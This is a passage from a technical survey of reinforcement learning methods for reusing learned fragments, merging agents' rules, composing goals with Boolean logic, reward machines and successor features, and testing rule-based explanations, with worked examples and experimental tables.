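However, Alvarez and colleagues did much of the work by choosing the simpler problems and their order, and by supplying 18 ready-made functions, including the logarithm, binary addition and "read the bit at this position". With functions for adding up the bits and taking a remainder, solving even-parity takes little more than adding up the bits, dividing by 2 and checking that the remainder is 0. XCSCF\* learned which functions to combine and ignored some it didn't need, such as multiplication, but it didn't have to invent any missing functions.

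A later system, *ConCS* (Nguyen, Browne and Zhang, 2022), finds the learning order by itself. Each of 19 problems had its own learning agent, and the agents shared a pool of solved functions. Nguyen and colleagues report 100% accuracy regardless of the order in which the problems arrived. People still have to supply a suitable collection of problems, and Nguyen and colleagues note that real datasets usually lack the easier problems that would teach the necessary building blocks.

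### Choosing which tasks share fragments

An agent that could borrow every fragment from every other task would have far too many to search. mXOF, a system that learns several tasks at once, estimates which tasks are worth borrowing from. Nguyen, Browne and Zhang (2020), in *Relatedness Measures to Aid the Transfer of Building Blocks among Multiple Tasks*, define the relatedness of task *a* to task *b* as

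$$R(a,b) = \frac{\sum_{f \in L_a \cap L_b} s_a(f)}{\sum_{f \in L_a} s_a(f)}$$

where *L*<sub>a</sub> is the list of the most useful fragments in task *a*, and *s*<sub>a</sub>(*f*) is the score of fragment *f* in that task. The measure is the share of *a*'s total score that belongs to fragments *b* also finds useful.

Relatedness can differ a lot between the two directions. At the start of training, a 37-bit Multiplexer has 37 single inputs on its list and an 11-bit parity puzzle has 11. If all of them have the same score, the Multiplexer's relatedness to the parity puzzle is 11/37, or about 0.30, and the parity puzzle's relatedness to the Multiplexer is 1. Whenever a task needs a fragment, mXOF draws a random threshold between 0.1 and 1 and considers only tasks whose relatedness reaches it. A task with a relatedness of 0.6 passes about 60% of the time, and one with 0.2 passes about 20% of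 the time. Each fragment must then pass a similar test.

Sharing helped when two 18-bit puzzles both needed the same groups of three bits. Their relatedness fell from a high starting value to about 0.6, and the system learned both faster than it learned either alone. With the 37-bit Multiplexer and the parity puzzle, relatedness settled at around 0.2 and sharing did no noticeable harm. It may have helped a little, since one of the 30 runs on the parity puzzle alone got stuck at 50%.

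Early values of the measure are unreliable because every task starts with the raw inputs, which makes the tasks look related. The measure also only compares expressions, so a fragment that uses input 3 would count as shared even if input 3 were a switch in one task and a distance in another.

On a dataset of animals, mXOF treated each of seven classes as a separate task. It reached 96.25% accuracy, which isn't significantly different from the 96.07% reached by a random forest, a standard method that combines many decision trees. Fragments helped little because the best rules mostly used the original attributes. For example, "has feathers" was enough to recognise a bird and wasn't needed for any other class, so mXOF found no link between birds and the other classes.

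Nearly all of these experiments involve only one decision per problem, so their success doesn't establish that reuse works in long tasks. The agent sees a string, answers and gets a reward, and its answer has no effect on the next string. A fragment that is wrong for 1% of strings therefore makes 1% of the answers wrong. In a long task, one wrong action can lead the agent into states where nobody has tested the fragment, as happened with the rules for LunarLander. *ConCS* does mention some work on longer tasks, in which code fragments helped XCS in mazes where different places look the same.

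### Why two good policies can make a bad one

Suppose an agent is walking towards a wide rock. Each step takes it one square forward and one square to the left or right, and it needs two steps to the same side to get past. Policies A and B always succeed, A by passing on the left and B by passing on the right.

A merged policy that takes A's action on the first step and B's on the second moves the agent left and then right, back in front of the rock. If the merged policy picks A or B at random on every step, the two choices differ half the time, so the agent hits the rock in half of all runs. Averaging the two directions is worse, because the agent then walks straight into the rock every time.

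Both policies' rules were correct, but "go left" has a high action value for A only because A will go left again. Once B takes over, that value no longer applies. B may also never have been to the left of the rock.

In this example, always giving A priority would work, as would following one policy until the agent has passed the rock. Resolving conflicts by ranking individual rules is less safe, because A's rule may rank higher in the first square and B's in the second. The merged policy can then fail even though it follows the rule with higher confidence at every step.

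### Merging the rules of eight agents

Liu (2026), in *Auditability Is Not One Property*, tested rule fusion, which means merging the rules of several agents into one policy with a conflict resolution procedure. The study is a single-author preprint from September 2026 that covers two small control tasks, CartPole and Acrobot, with eight networks for each. The networks differed only in their random seeds. Liu's method works like this:

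1. Let an agent play at random and use its games to divide each sensor reading into four bins. CartPole has four readings and therefore 256 combinations of bins, while Acrobot has six readings and 4,096 combinations.
2. Go through each network's training record and count its actions in every combination.
3. Turn a combination into a rule if the network took the same action there at least 8 times and on at least 70% of its visits. That percentage is the rule's *confidence*.
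4. During play, look up the current combination in all eight sets of rules. If the matching rules agree, take their action. If they disagree, follow the one with the highest confidence.
5. If no rule matches, use a fallback, which averages the eight networks' scores for each action and takes the highest.

All eight agents use the same bins so that their rules can be compared. When Liu let each agent set its own bins, the edges of bins with the same label differed by up to 0.157 in the units of the readings. Merging rules that use those bins would be like merging rules from two agents when `enemy_near` means 40 pixels in one agent's rules and 60 pixels in the other's.

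Confidence measures how consistently a network took an action, not how well the action worked. If a network pushed left on 18 of 20 visits and the pole fell every time, the rule "push left" would still have a confidence of 90%.

Liu argues that "auditable" covers six separate properties and that having one doesn't imply having another:

| Property | What it means here | CartPole | Acrobot |
|---|---|---|---|
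| Trace integrity | Replaying the recorded actions reproduces the record exactly, and nobody has altered it | Yes | Yes |
| Lossless coding | A program can rebuild the full record from a compressed copy | Yes | Yes |
| Rule coverage | Share of the merged policy's steps on which a rule matched | 98.3% | 95.7% |
| Behavioural agreement | How often two networks choose the same action in new states | 51.38% | Not measured |
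| Composition quality | Average return of the merged policy | 205.96 | −443.37 |
| Value-model reliability | Whether estimated action values are good enough to combine the agents that way instead | No | No |

The first two concern only the record. When Liu changed one reward in a copy of the CartPole record, the checking program rejected the copy at the first step. The check is useful for detecting tampering, but an agent whose record passes can still play badly.

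### Agents with similar rules can act differently

Liu measured the overlap between two agents' rules as the number of rules they share, divided by the number that at least one of them has. In CartPole, the average over all 28 pairs of agents was 0.56. One pair had an overlap of 0.58, and their rules gave the same action in all 77 combinations they had in common.

These two agents' networks chose the same action in only 51.38% of 10,000 new states, half from each agent's own games, even though the agents look very similar on paper. Guessing each agent's more common action in its own states would have been right 51.32% of the time.

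The two percentages are close because each network almost always pushed in one direction in the other agent's states, while each agent pushed left and right about equally often in its own. The first network pushed left 4,994 times out of 5,000 in the second agent's states, and the second network pushed right every time in the first agent's states. A network that always pushes the same way agrees with another exactly as often as the other pushes that way, which here is about half the time. The agents therefore seem to spend their time in different states.

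Liu suggests that four bins per reading may be too coarse for the rules to reveal this, because two networks can match in their most common action for a combination and still differ in many of the states inside it. The rules' limited coverage could be another reason, since on average one agent's rules covered only 47.7% of its steps in new games. They matched its network's action on 88.7% of those steps.

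The comparison covers only one pair of agents, and the pair is unusual because the first agent earned the maximum return of 500 in the main evaluation, while the second earned 131, the lowest of the eight. This pair is enough to show that overlapping rules don't guarantee similar behaviour, but we can't infer from it how often the other 27 pairs would disagree.

The merged rules also played worse than most of the agents. These are average returns over the same 100 CartPole games:

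| Policy | Average return |
|---|---|
| Each of the four best networks | 500 |
| The fallback alone | 500 |
| Average of the eight networks | 330.86 |
| Merged rules with the fallback | 205.96 |
| The network with the highest return in training | 163.65 |
| The worst network | 131.11 |

Liu mainly compares the merged policy with the network that had the highest return in training, and the merged policy beat it by 42.31. But that network turned out to be one of the weaker ones, so Liu calls the result exploratory.

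The return fell to 206 because the rules decided 98.3% of the steps, replacing a fallback that would have scored 500 by itself. Conflicts can't explain the low score, because the matching rules disagreed on only 0.4% of steps. In exchange for the lower return, a person can see which agent's rule made each decision and whether the others disagreed, which the averaged networks don't show.

### When nearly every decision is a conflict

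In Acrobot, the agents' rules overlapped much less, with an average overlap of 0.096. Only two combinations had a rule from all eight agents, and the rules conflicted in both. The matching rules conflicted on 89.2% of the merged policy's steps.

None of the eight networks could solve the task when it always took its highest-rated action. Each scored −500, the lowest possible return. The merged policy did slightly better at −443.37. But when Liu ignored confidence and picked one of the matching rules at random, the return rose to −187.02. Five more runs averaged −198.82, so the improvement was repeatable. Completely random actions scored −498.71, so the matching rules must have contained useful information that was lost when they were ranked by confidence.

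The cause was largely a mismatch between how Liu made the rules and how the agents chose actions in the test. During training, a network picks actions at random according to its probabilities, which lets it explore, but in the test it always takes the most probable one. Suppose a network gives one action a probability of 60% everywhere in a combination of bins. Its training record contains that action about 60% of the time, which is below the 70% limit, so there is no rule, even though the network would take that action every time in the test.

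Liu rebuilt the rules from the same recorded states, but with each network's highest-rated action in place of the one it had happened to take:

| How the merged policy settles conflicts | Rules from sampled training actions | Rules from highest-rated actions |
|---|---|---|
| Highest confidence | −443.37 | −141.77 |
| Random matching rule | −187.02 | −234.26 |

Coverage and the conflict rate hardly changed, so the improvement came from the actions in the rules and their confidence. The original rules also counted actions from early in training, when the networks were still poor, and replacing those may have helped. In CartPole, the same rebuilding lowered the return from 205.96 to 191.41, so matching the two procedures doesn't always improve the return.

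Liu leaves open why the merged rules succeed when every network fails. The networks do better when they sample their actions, with the best one at −332.14, so they may otherwise be getting stuck in a repetitive pattern that a little variety breaks. Switching between the rules of different agents could break such a pattern too.

### Enforcing the rules during training

Liu also tried making agents follow their own rules while they were still learning. Whenever a rule matched, the agent had to take its action. Every 50 games, a program updated the rules from the agent's latest play. The results for the eight CartPole agents were very mixed:

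| Ordinary training | Trained with enforced rules, rules still on | The same network with the rules switched off |
|---|---|---|
| 500.0 | 182.3 | 127.8 |
| 500.0 | 96.1 | 486.4 |
| 500.0 | 403.2 | 120.8 |
| 500.0 | 161.2 | 165.4 |
| 201.3 | 149.2 | 80.0 |
| 153.8 | 500.0 | 217.9 |
| 131.0 | 293.5 | 365.1 |
| 130.2 | 387.1 | 237.6 |
| **Average: 327.0** | **271.6** | **225.1** |

With the rules on, three agents improved and five got worse, including all four that had reached 500. Part of this pattern could be chance, since an agent at the maximum can only stay there or fall, while an agent at 130 has room to rise. Training the same agents again might produce a similar pattern. In Acrobot, every agent scored −500 with and without enforced rules, so that task doesn't show whether the rules help or hurt.

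The effect of rules on training is a better reason to distrust the method than its average return. The learning algorithm adjusts a network by raising or lowering the logarithm of the probability of the action it took. When a rule forces an action, that probability is fixed at 1 and its logarithm at 0, so the network learns nothing about its choice on that step. This happened on between 37% and 74% of training steps.

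The rules also produced their own evidence. If a rule forces the agent to push left, the record fills with left pushes, which raise the rule's confidence. On average, 68% of the observations behind the final rules came from forced actions. In all eight runs, the program never withdrew a rule or changed its action.

Coverage in new games rose from 47.7% to 76.1% as a result, but the rules' agreement with the network on the steps they covered fell from 88.7% to 67.6%. The higher coverage therefore does not show that the rules describe the agent better. In one case, the network scored 486.4 alone and 96.1 when its rules overrode it.

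Softer guidance, like the partial policy in *Sample-Efficient Neurosymbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning*, might avoid some of this, because the agent can still try other actions and find out that a rule is wrong.

### A checklist for merging

Liu's experiments are too small to establish how well merging works in general, but they are a good source of things to check:

1. **Use shared facts.** Run every agent's facts on the same states and look for facts that have the same name but different truth values. Then check that each agent mostly takes one action in the states that a condition covers. If it doesn't, the facts are too coarse for the rule to describe it.
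2. **Measure coverage on a fixed set of states.** An agent can raise its own coverage just by staying in states where it has rules. It's also worth recording how often the fallback decides. When Liu required a confidence of 90% in an early trial, no rule matched on any step, so the "merged" policy was only the fallback.
3. **Count the conflicts, and test how the policy settles them.** Replace the ranking with a random choice among the matching rules. If the return rises, the ranking is doing harm. For tasks like the one with the rock, also record which agent's rule decided each step, because frequent switching between agents is a warning sign even when every single choice looks reasonable.
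4. **Select actions in the same way when making the rules and when using them.** If the merged policy will always take the best-rated action, the rules should come from best-rated actions too. They should also come from the finished agents, not from everything the agents tried while learning.
5. **Test the merged policy in new games.** Its parts may all have worked separately, so only a test of the whole policy can reveal failures like the one at the rock. Run every original agent and the fallback in the same games, and decide beforehand which of them the merged policy has to beat. In CartPole, this choice made the difference between a gain of 42 points over the agent with the best training record and a loss of 294 to the agents that played best in the test.

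## Combining learned goals with and, or and not

Rule fusion can fail because each agent's rules are based on the assumption that the same agent will also choose the next action. Combining the agents' goals instead of their actions may be safer. An agent that has learned to collect blue objects and to collect squares could then follow the instruction "blue and square" without further training. Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman (2020) proved in *A Boolean Task Algebra For Reinforcement Learning* that this method is exact for a restricted family of tasks.

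In these tasks, the agent has to reach one of several goal states, and the task ends there. There is no discounting, and the method makes four assumptions:

1. All the tasks have the same states, actions and transitions.
2. An action in a given state always has the same result.
3. The tasks differ only in the rewards at the goal states. Every other step has the same reward in all of them.
4. A goal state pays one of two rewards, a high one if the task wants that goal and a low one if it doesn't.

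"And", "or" and "not" then become arithmetic on the rewards. At each goal, the reward for "A and B" is the lower of A's and B's rewards, and the reward for "A or B" is the higher. The reward for "not A" is the high reward plus the low reward minus A's reward, which swaps high and low.

The fourth assumption makes these operations obey the laws of ordinary logic. Without it, if rewards range from 0 to 1 and a goal has a reward of 0.5 in task A, it also has a reward of 0.5 in "not A", and therefore in "A and not A", which should give every goal a reward of 0. The combined policies are still optimal for the combined rewards without this assumption. In *Composition and Zero-Shot Transfer with Lattice Structures in Reinforcement Learning*, Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman later rebuilt the theory on lattices, a more general structure than Boolean logic.

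### Why ordinary action values aren't enough

Suppose an agent is standing at a junction. Goal g1 is 2 steps to the left, g2 is 6 steps up and g3 is 3 steps to the right. Each step costs 0.1, a wanted goal pays 1 and an unwanted one pays 0. Task A wants g1 or g2, and task B wants g2 or g3, so only g2 satisfies "A and B". An obvious way to combine the tasks is to take the lower of their action values:

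| First step | Value in A | Value in B | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Up | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Right | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

In task A, going left reaches g1 in two steps, which is worth 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Going right is still worth 0.6, because the agent can turn back and reach g1 in four steps in total.

The minimum is highest for going right, so the agent steps right. From there, the minimum is 0.6 for going back and 0.5 for going on, so it turns back. It repeats these two steps forever and never heads for g2.

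Averaging the values, which earlier researchers used to approximate "and", doesn't help. Left and right tie at 0.65, up gets 0.55, and the agent wanders between g1 and g3. In a blog post, Nangue Tasse shows the same failure in a video game, where an agent that should collect a blue square gets stuck between a beige square and a blue circle.

An ordinary action value reflects only the best goal the agent can reach after that action. At the junction, each task has a wanted goal closer than g2. Even the values for going up come from turning back and going to g1 or g3. None of the six values contains information about g2, so no formula could recover that information from them.

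### A separate value for each goal

An *extended value function* stores a separate value for each possible goal state, including those that are undesirable for the task. During training, the agent gets a large penalty whenever it aims for one goal and ends up at another. At the junction, a penalty of 10 would be more than enough.

The agent keeps a list of the goals it has found, and after each step it updates its values for all of them. One walk to g1 therefore improves its estimate of the route there and teaches it to avoid g1 when aiming for g2.

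These are the formulas for combining extended values:

$$\bar Q_{A \wedge B} = \min\{\bar Q_A, \bar Q_B\}, \qquad \bar Q_{A \vee B} = \max\{\bar Q_A, \bar Q_B\}, \qquad \bar Q_{\neg A} = (\bar Q_U + \bar Q_\varnothing) - \bar Q_A$$

*U* is the universal task, in which every goal is desirable, and ∅ is the empty task, in which none is. Each formula applies separately to every combination of state, goal and action. To act, the agent finds the goal and action with the highest value and takes that action.

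At the junction, the values for the best first step towards each goal are:

| Task | g1 | g2 | g3 | The agent goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.4 | −0.3 | left |
| B | −0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 | right |
| Universal | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.7 | left |
| Empty | −0.2 | −0.6 | −0.3 | left |
| A and B | −0.2 | 0.4 | −0.3 | up |
| A or B | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.7 | left |
| Not A | −0.2 | −0.6 | 0.7 | right |

For "A and B", g2 is now the only goal with a positive value, so the agent goes up.

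### Why the combined policy is optimal

Since every step costs the same in every task, the best route to g2 is the same whether or not the task wants g2. An extended value therefore splits into two parts:

$$\bar Q_M(s,g,a) = C(s,g,a) + r_M(g)$$

*C* is the total reward along the best route to goal *g* after action *a*, and *r*<sub>M</sub> is what task *M* pays at the goal. For g2, *C* is −0.6 when the agent goes up. Because *C* is the same for A and B, it can move outside the minimum:

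$$\min\{C + r_A,\; C + r_B\} = C + \min\{r_A, r_B\}$$

The right-hand side is the extended value of "A and B" by definition. The same argument works for "or" with the maximum. For "not A", adding the universal and empty values and subtracting A's leaves *C* plus the swapped reward. The highest value over all goals is then the ordinary optimal value of the combined task. With ordinary action values, the best goal for each task is selected before the minimum is taken, so g2 has already been discarded.

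"Optimal" means earning the most reward, though, and the agent can do that without satisfying the formula. If g2 were 13 steps away, its value in "A and B" would be −0.3, while g1 would still have −0.2. The agent would go to g1, which is not a desired goal in task B. A higher reward for desired goals would fix this, but it wouldn't help with a contradiction such as "A and not A", which no goal satisfies. The agent then goes to g1 because ending the task there loses the least reward.

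### How well it works in practice

Nangue Tasse and colleagues first tested the method in Four Rooms, a grid with one goal in each room. The agent learned two base tasks, "go to a top room" and "go to a left room". It could then solve all 16 tasks that can be made by combining them with "and", "or" and "not". For "neither top nor left", it went to the bottom-right room, although reaching that room completes neither base task.

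They also tested a video game in which the agent sees an 84 × 84 image and picks up squares and circles in three colours. After learning "blue" and "square", it could collect blue squares, anything blue or square, or anything that was blue or square but not both. The blog post adds a third base task, "purple", and builds all 64 possible tasks from the three. Three yes-or-no properties could give 256 tasks, but no object is both purple and blue, so there are only six kinds of object and 2<sup>6</sup> = 64 possible sets to collect.

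The assumptions are stricter than the method needs in these environments. Nangue Tasse and colleagues gave extra reward for getting close to goals, let tasks end in different states, and made the agent sometimes slip in the wrong direction. The combined policies were mostly identical or very close to the optimal ones. But Four Rooms is a small grid, and a slip there usually adds only a few steps.

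### Two value functions are enough

The Boolean task algebra needs relatively few base tasks. Nangue Tasse and colleagues used seven for a version of Four Rooms with 40 goals, whereas a method limited to "or" needs 40. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof (June 2026) prove in *A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra* that two base tasks are enough for any number of goals if the four assumptions hold.

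The table for the junction shows why. In every row, the value for a wanted goal is the same as in the universal task, and the value for an unwanted goal is the same as in the empty task. A program can therefore work out which goals the formula wants and copy the matching values. For "A and B", it finds that {g1, g2} and {g2, g3} have only g2 in common. It takes 0.4 for g2 from the universal task, and −0.2 and −0.3 for g1 and g3 from the empty task. (The two tasks differ by exactly 1 for each goal, so here even one of them would do.)

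The agent can solve so many tasks because it has already learned the best route to every goal, and the formula only selects which goals count. Four Rooms has four goals and therefore 16 tasks, one for each subset of the goals.

An earlier paper had noticed that the values can take only these two forms. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof formalized the result and tested whether extra base tasks help in practice, where learned values are never exact. In grids with 4, 8 and 16 goals, both methods eventually played optimally, but the two-function method did so sooner. In the video game, the method with base tasks needed less training per value function but more in total, and the final returns were similar. Selecting values was faster than calculating minimums and maximums, and the gap widened with the number of goals.

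### When actions have random results

When actions have random outcomes, an action may be a good choice for reaching any one of a set of goals but a poor choice for reaching each particular goal in the set. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof prove this with a game that has one starting state and a separate action for every non-empty set of goals. The action for a set of *n* goals carries a penalty of 0.5/*n*² and takes the agent to one of those goals at random.

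With three goals and a task that wants g1 or g2, some of the choices are:

- The action for {g1} always succeeds and is worth 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.
- The action for {g1, g2} also always succeeds but costs less, so it is worth 1 − 0.125 = 0.875.
- The action for all three goals succeeds two times out of three and is worth about 0.61.

The action for exactly the wanted set is always best. Three goals therefore need seven different policies, and 16 goals need 65,535.

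With extended values, the agent misses the best action here. An agent that aims for g1 alone gets the large penalty if it lands on g2, so it learns to use the action for {g1}. Combining the values for g1 and g2 with "or" then gives a policy worth 0.5 instead of 0.875. This is a worst case, and many random environments are much easier, but it rules out any general method that needs only a few policies.

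Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof also made the agent slip in their grids, with a probability of up to 50%, and retrained both methods each time. Both stayed close to the optimal return when slips were rare and fell below it when they were common. The method with base tasks fell further, particularly for formulas with many negations. This table shows how much more the two-function method earned with 16 goals, where a wanted goal pays 2:

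| Share of base tasks in the formula with "not" | 10% slips | 30% slips | 50% slips | Observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 5 |
| 20–40% | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.51 | 146 |
| 40–60% | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.85 | 1497 |
| 60–80% | 0.04 | 0.23 | 1.34 | 184 |
| 80–100% | 0.04 | 0.30 | 2.34 | 7 |

The first and last rows have too few observations to be reliable, but the middle three show the same trend. A likely reason is that the formula for "not" adds two learned values and subtracts a third. If each is wrong by 0.1, the result can be wrong by 0.3, whereas a minimum or maximum returns one of its inputs. In the video game, the two methods did equally well at every slip rate, perhaps because only one of the five tasks used "not".

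### Putting goals in order

"And" can't express "fetch the key, then go to the door", because it describes a single final state. A *reward machine* adds the order. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, define it as a small set of stages, with rules that use facts about the environment to decide when to change stage and what reward to pay. They give the example of an agent that has to bring coffee to an office without breaking any decorations:

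| Stage | What happens | Next stage | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coffee yet | The agent reaches the coffee | Has coffee | 0 |
| No coffee yet | The agent breaks a decoration | End | 0 |
| Has coffee | The agent reaches the office | End | 1 |
| Has coffee | The agent breaks a decoration | End | 0 |

Reward machines are goal rules. The agent's policy depends on both its position and the machine's current stage, because the agent should act differently in the same corridor depending on whether it has coffee. Reward machines can express sequences, loops and alternatives, but they can't count without limit. A machine needs only a few stages to reward the third visit to a room, but it would need infinitely many to reward equal numbers of visits to two rooms.

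Because the machine is readable, a program can also use it to speed up learning. If the agent walks into the office without coffee, it gets no reward. The program can calculate that the same step would have given a reward of 1 in the "has coffee" stage, and the agent learns from that experience too. Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that basic Q-learning with this addition still converges to an optimal policy.

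They also tried learning a separate skill for each change of stage, which is faster but can be short-sighted. Suppose one coffee machine is 3 steps from the agent and 10 from the office, and another is 5 steps from the agent and 4 from the office. Because the coffee skill is trained only to get coffee quickly, it leads the agent to the first machine, and the whole trip takes 13 steps instead of 9.

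### Skill Machines

An agent with one skill for blue objects and another for boxes can fetch a blue object and then a box. But it can't fetch "a blue object that isn't a box, then a box that isn't blue", because each step needs a new combination of skills. Nangue Tasse, Jarvis and colleagues (2022), in *Skill Machines*, handle such tasks by using a Boolean formula at every stage of a reward machine:

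1. The agent learns extended value functions for basic facts, such as "at a button".
2. A person writes the task in linear temporal logic, which adds words such as "eventually", "always" and "until" to "and", "or" and "not". A program turns it into a reward machine.
3. The program plans over the machine's stages to find the best next stage and the changes of stage that would make success impossible.
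4. For each stage, it combines the learned values into a skill that reaches the best next stage and avoids the bad ones.

Conditions such as "never enter a blue region" depend on the whole route, but extended values cover only where it ends. The agent therefore records which conditions it has broken since the current skill began and includes this record in the goal. This makes "at a button, having crossed a blue region" and "at a button, not having crossed one" different goals, so the agent can use the ordinary formulas to choose between them.

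The resulting policy always completes the task if the learned values are exact, actions have predictable results, and the agent can trigger every change of stage from anywhere. A ledge that the agent can jump down but not climb could break the last condition. The policy may not take the shortest route, because the program plans each stage separately and can also choose a coffee machine that makes the whole route longer.

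In the office, the agent spent 100,000 steps learning 11 basic skills. It then performed near-optimally on four tasks without more training. The hardest task was to deliver all the mail, then deliver coffee while people were in the office, and then patrol the rooms, all without breaking a decoration. Ordinary Q-learning failed to learn this task in 400,000 steps, and so did the method with added experience, although it is proven to converge. The short-sighted method succeeded. When Nangue Tasse and colleagues let the combined agent continue learning, it corrected its detours.

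Results were weaker when neural networks estimated the values from images. The agent was close to optimal on average, but on the two tasks with the hardest conditions, small errors sometimes combined to make it fail.

### Weighing goals instead of joining them

Sometimes a person wants a trade-off, such as good coffee without too long a walk. *Successor features* suit this kind of goal. The agent learns how much of each feature, such as distance or coffee quality, it can expect if it follows a certain policy. If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, the action value is the same weighted sum of these expected totals:

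$$Q^{\pi}_{w}(s,a) = \psi^{\pi}(s,a) \cdot w$$

Here ψ is the list of expected totals and *w* is the list of weights. This resembles reward decomposition, but the weights can change after training. DeepMind's *Fast reinforcement learning through the composition of behaviours* gives the example of a route to work with a length of 4, a coffee rating of 3 and a food rating of 5. With weights of −1.5, 1 and 0, the route is worth −6 + 3 + 0 = −3. If the agent is hungry one day and gives food a weight of 1, it can calculate that the same route is now worth 2 without walking it again.

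*Generalized policy improvement* combines several known policies. At every step, the agent calculates how much reward it would get by taking each possible action and then following each known policy. It takes the action that gives the highest reward under any of those policies, so the new policy can switch between the old ones. *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction* (2018) states that the new policy is at least as good as any of the policies it combines, provided these reward calculations are accurate.

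DeepMind tested this on a grid with two kinds of object, coffee and food. The agent had learned a separate policy for seeking each. When the task changed to seeking coffee and avoiding food, the agent immediately behaved reasonably, although it had never learned to avoid anything. But the method can miss the best policy. In the commuting example, the agent would never go to one café and then the other unless it already knew a policy that connected them.

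The Boolean task algebra also uses generalized policy improvement, with one policy for each goal. Its guarantee is stronger because one of those policies is always best when actions are predictable and there is a single goal to reach. In the random game with three goals, the combined policy is still as good as the policy for g1 alone, but neither policy includes the better action for {g1, g2}.

A weighted sum of features can't express every logical formula. Suppose the features are "blue" and "square", and the task is to collect objects that are blue or square but not both. Both weights must be positive, but then a blue square gets their sum, which is the highest reward. A third feature, "blue and square", with a weight of −2 would solve this if the other weights are 1. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) shows that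 some guarantees remain even if the reward isn't an exact weighted sum of the features.

### A readable goal with an unreadable route

Nangue Tasse and colleagues describe the Boolean task algebra as a step towards interpretable reinforcement learning and "safer agents whose goals are readily interpretable by humans". The goals are easy to read, and the formula determines exactly which end states give the high reward.

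The policy is much harder to interpret. In the video game, a neural network estimates the value of each action for each goal. Its published layer sizes imply about 1.7 million weights. The formulas combine only the network's outputs, so they don't explain how it recognizes a blue square or why the agent goes left around an obstacle. Additive value rules would at least show which facts raise or lower an estimate.

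An extended value function helps explain an agent's behaviour, because the goal with the highest value is the one the agent is currently heading for. If an agent with the instruction "blue and square" walks towards a purple square, a person can check that object's value in each base task. A suspiciously high value in "blue" suggests the fault is in that value function, not in the formula. Finding out why the network made the mistake requires other methods.

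The program that labels the environment must also ground the formula's facts correctly. If it doesn't count a cracked vase as a broken decoration, the agent can crack every vase and still satisfy "never break a decoration". The formula also leaves out anything its author didn't think of, such as a rule against blocking a doorway on the way to the coffee.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues argue that Skill Machines help assure safety because the policy provably follows its specification. The proof assumes exact values, and their agents sometimes failed when networks estimated those values from images. Checking whether a trained agent stays out of blue regions therefore requires watching it in levels where the shortest route goes through one.

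## Testing whether a rule explanation is true and usable

People can misjudge an agent even with its rules in front of them. The rules may not match the agent, or may match it only in familiar states. They may be too long to follow, or they may be clear and correct but no help with the decision at hand. Each of these problems needs its own test:

| Question | Test |
|---|---|
| Do the rules match the agent? | Compare their actions with the agent's in states it has visited (fidelity) |
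| Do they predict it in new states? | Repeat the comparison in levels that played no part in making the rules, including altered levels |
| Can a person work out the agent's action from them? | Show people a state and the rules, ask for the action, and check the answer against what the agent does |
| Do they help the person decide better? | Set a decision with a known right answer, such as which of two agents to use, and give the rules to a random half of the people |

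Rules can match an agent well and be easy to follow, yet still not help people predict what it will do. Suppose the rules match the agent in 80% of new states and people follow the rules correctly 90% of the time. Ignoring cases where a mistake happens to give the right answer, people then predict the agent correctly in about 72% of states. If the agent moves right in 75% of states, someone who always predicts "right" does better without reading the rules.

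The third test also depends on the wording of the question. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), people read text about two simulated rescue agents and chose the next move "according to the explanation". This wording tests whether people can understand the explanation, and they could answer correctly every time even if the explanation were false.

Studies also need a group without explanations. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* is a good model. One group saw only a strategy game, a second also saw highlighted parts of the image, a third saw the game with reward bars, and a fourth saw everything. This design can separate the effect of each explanation from what people learn just by watching.

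### Running an explanation as a policy

The first two tests need no people if a program can turn the explanation into actions. Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*, did this with written answers to questions such as "When will you push left?" Their method works like this:

1. Record about 10,000 steps of a trained network's play, and divide each sensor reading into levels such as "low" and "high".
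2. For each action, group similar states together. Keep the readings that have the same level in all of a group's most common states.
3. Put these conditions into a sentence with a fixed template. (A language model only translates the user's question into a database search.)
4. Turn each condition back into a rule. Its weight is the share of matching states in which the network took that action.
5. Let the rules play. The action with the highest total weight wins, and a state that matches no condition borrows the nearest one.

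The program can then measure coverage, fidelity and return. It also counts conditions that appear under more than one action, because a reader learns very little from seeing the same condition given for going left and going right.

An older method called APE shows how a true explanation can be useless. In CartPole and MountainCar, with only two levels per reading, APE produced no explanation because the network's actions weren't limited to particular combinations of levels. It would have been correct to say that the network takes such an action "in any condition", but that wouldn't help anyone predict its next action.

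The new method always produced an explanation, but the rules often performed poorly. In the same two-level comparison, they matched the network on about 73% of steps in CartPole and 41% in LunarLander, and their returns were poor in both. They did better in MountainCar with five levels, where they matched the network on 92% of steps and sometimes finished the task.

Terra and colleagues, several of whom work at the telecoms company Ericsson, also tested a simulated phone network. Agents tilt the antennas of seven base stations to improve reception for 10,000 users:

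| Policy | Fidelity | Average reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Original neural network | – | 0.554 |
| APE, two levels | 72.0% | 0.527 |
| New method, two levels, adjusted to reduce repeated conditions | 70.4% | 0.544 |
| New method, six levels | 78.9% | 0.497 |
| New method, six levels, adjusted for fidelity | 80.2% | 0.505 |

The rule set that matched the network least earned the most reward of the four. The best rule set for understanding what the network does is therefore different from the best one for replacing it.

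Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, found an even larger gap in LunarLander. A decision tree agreed with a neural network in 78% of states but earned 46% of the network's return. A logistic regression, which scores each action by a weighted sum of the readings, agreed in 73% of states and earned 198%. Their network for the game MsPacman took the same action in all 173,506 recorded states, so the fact that every readable copy matched it perfectly is not a test of the method.

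Running an explanation tests slightly more than its text. A reader of one of the telecom answers doesn't know how to add up the weights or find the nearest condition, and would have to guess in those cases. The study by Terra and colleagues had no human participants, so its scores don't show how well a reader would do.

### Following a tree without understanding it

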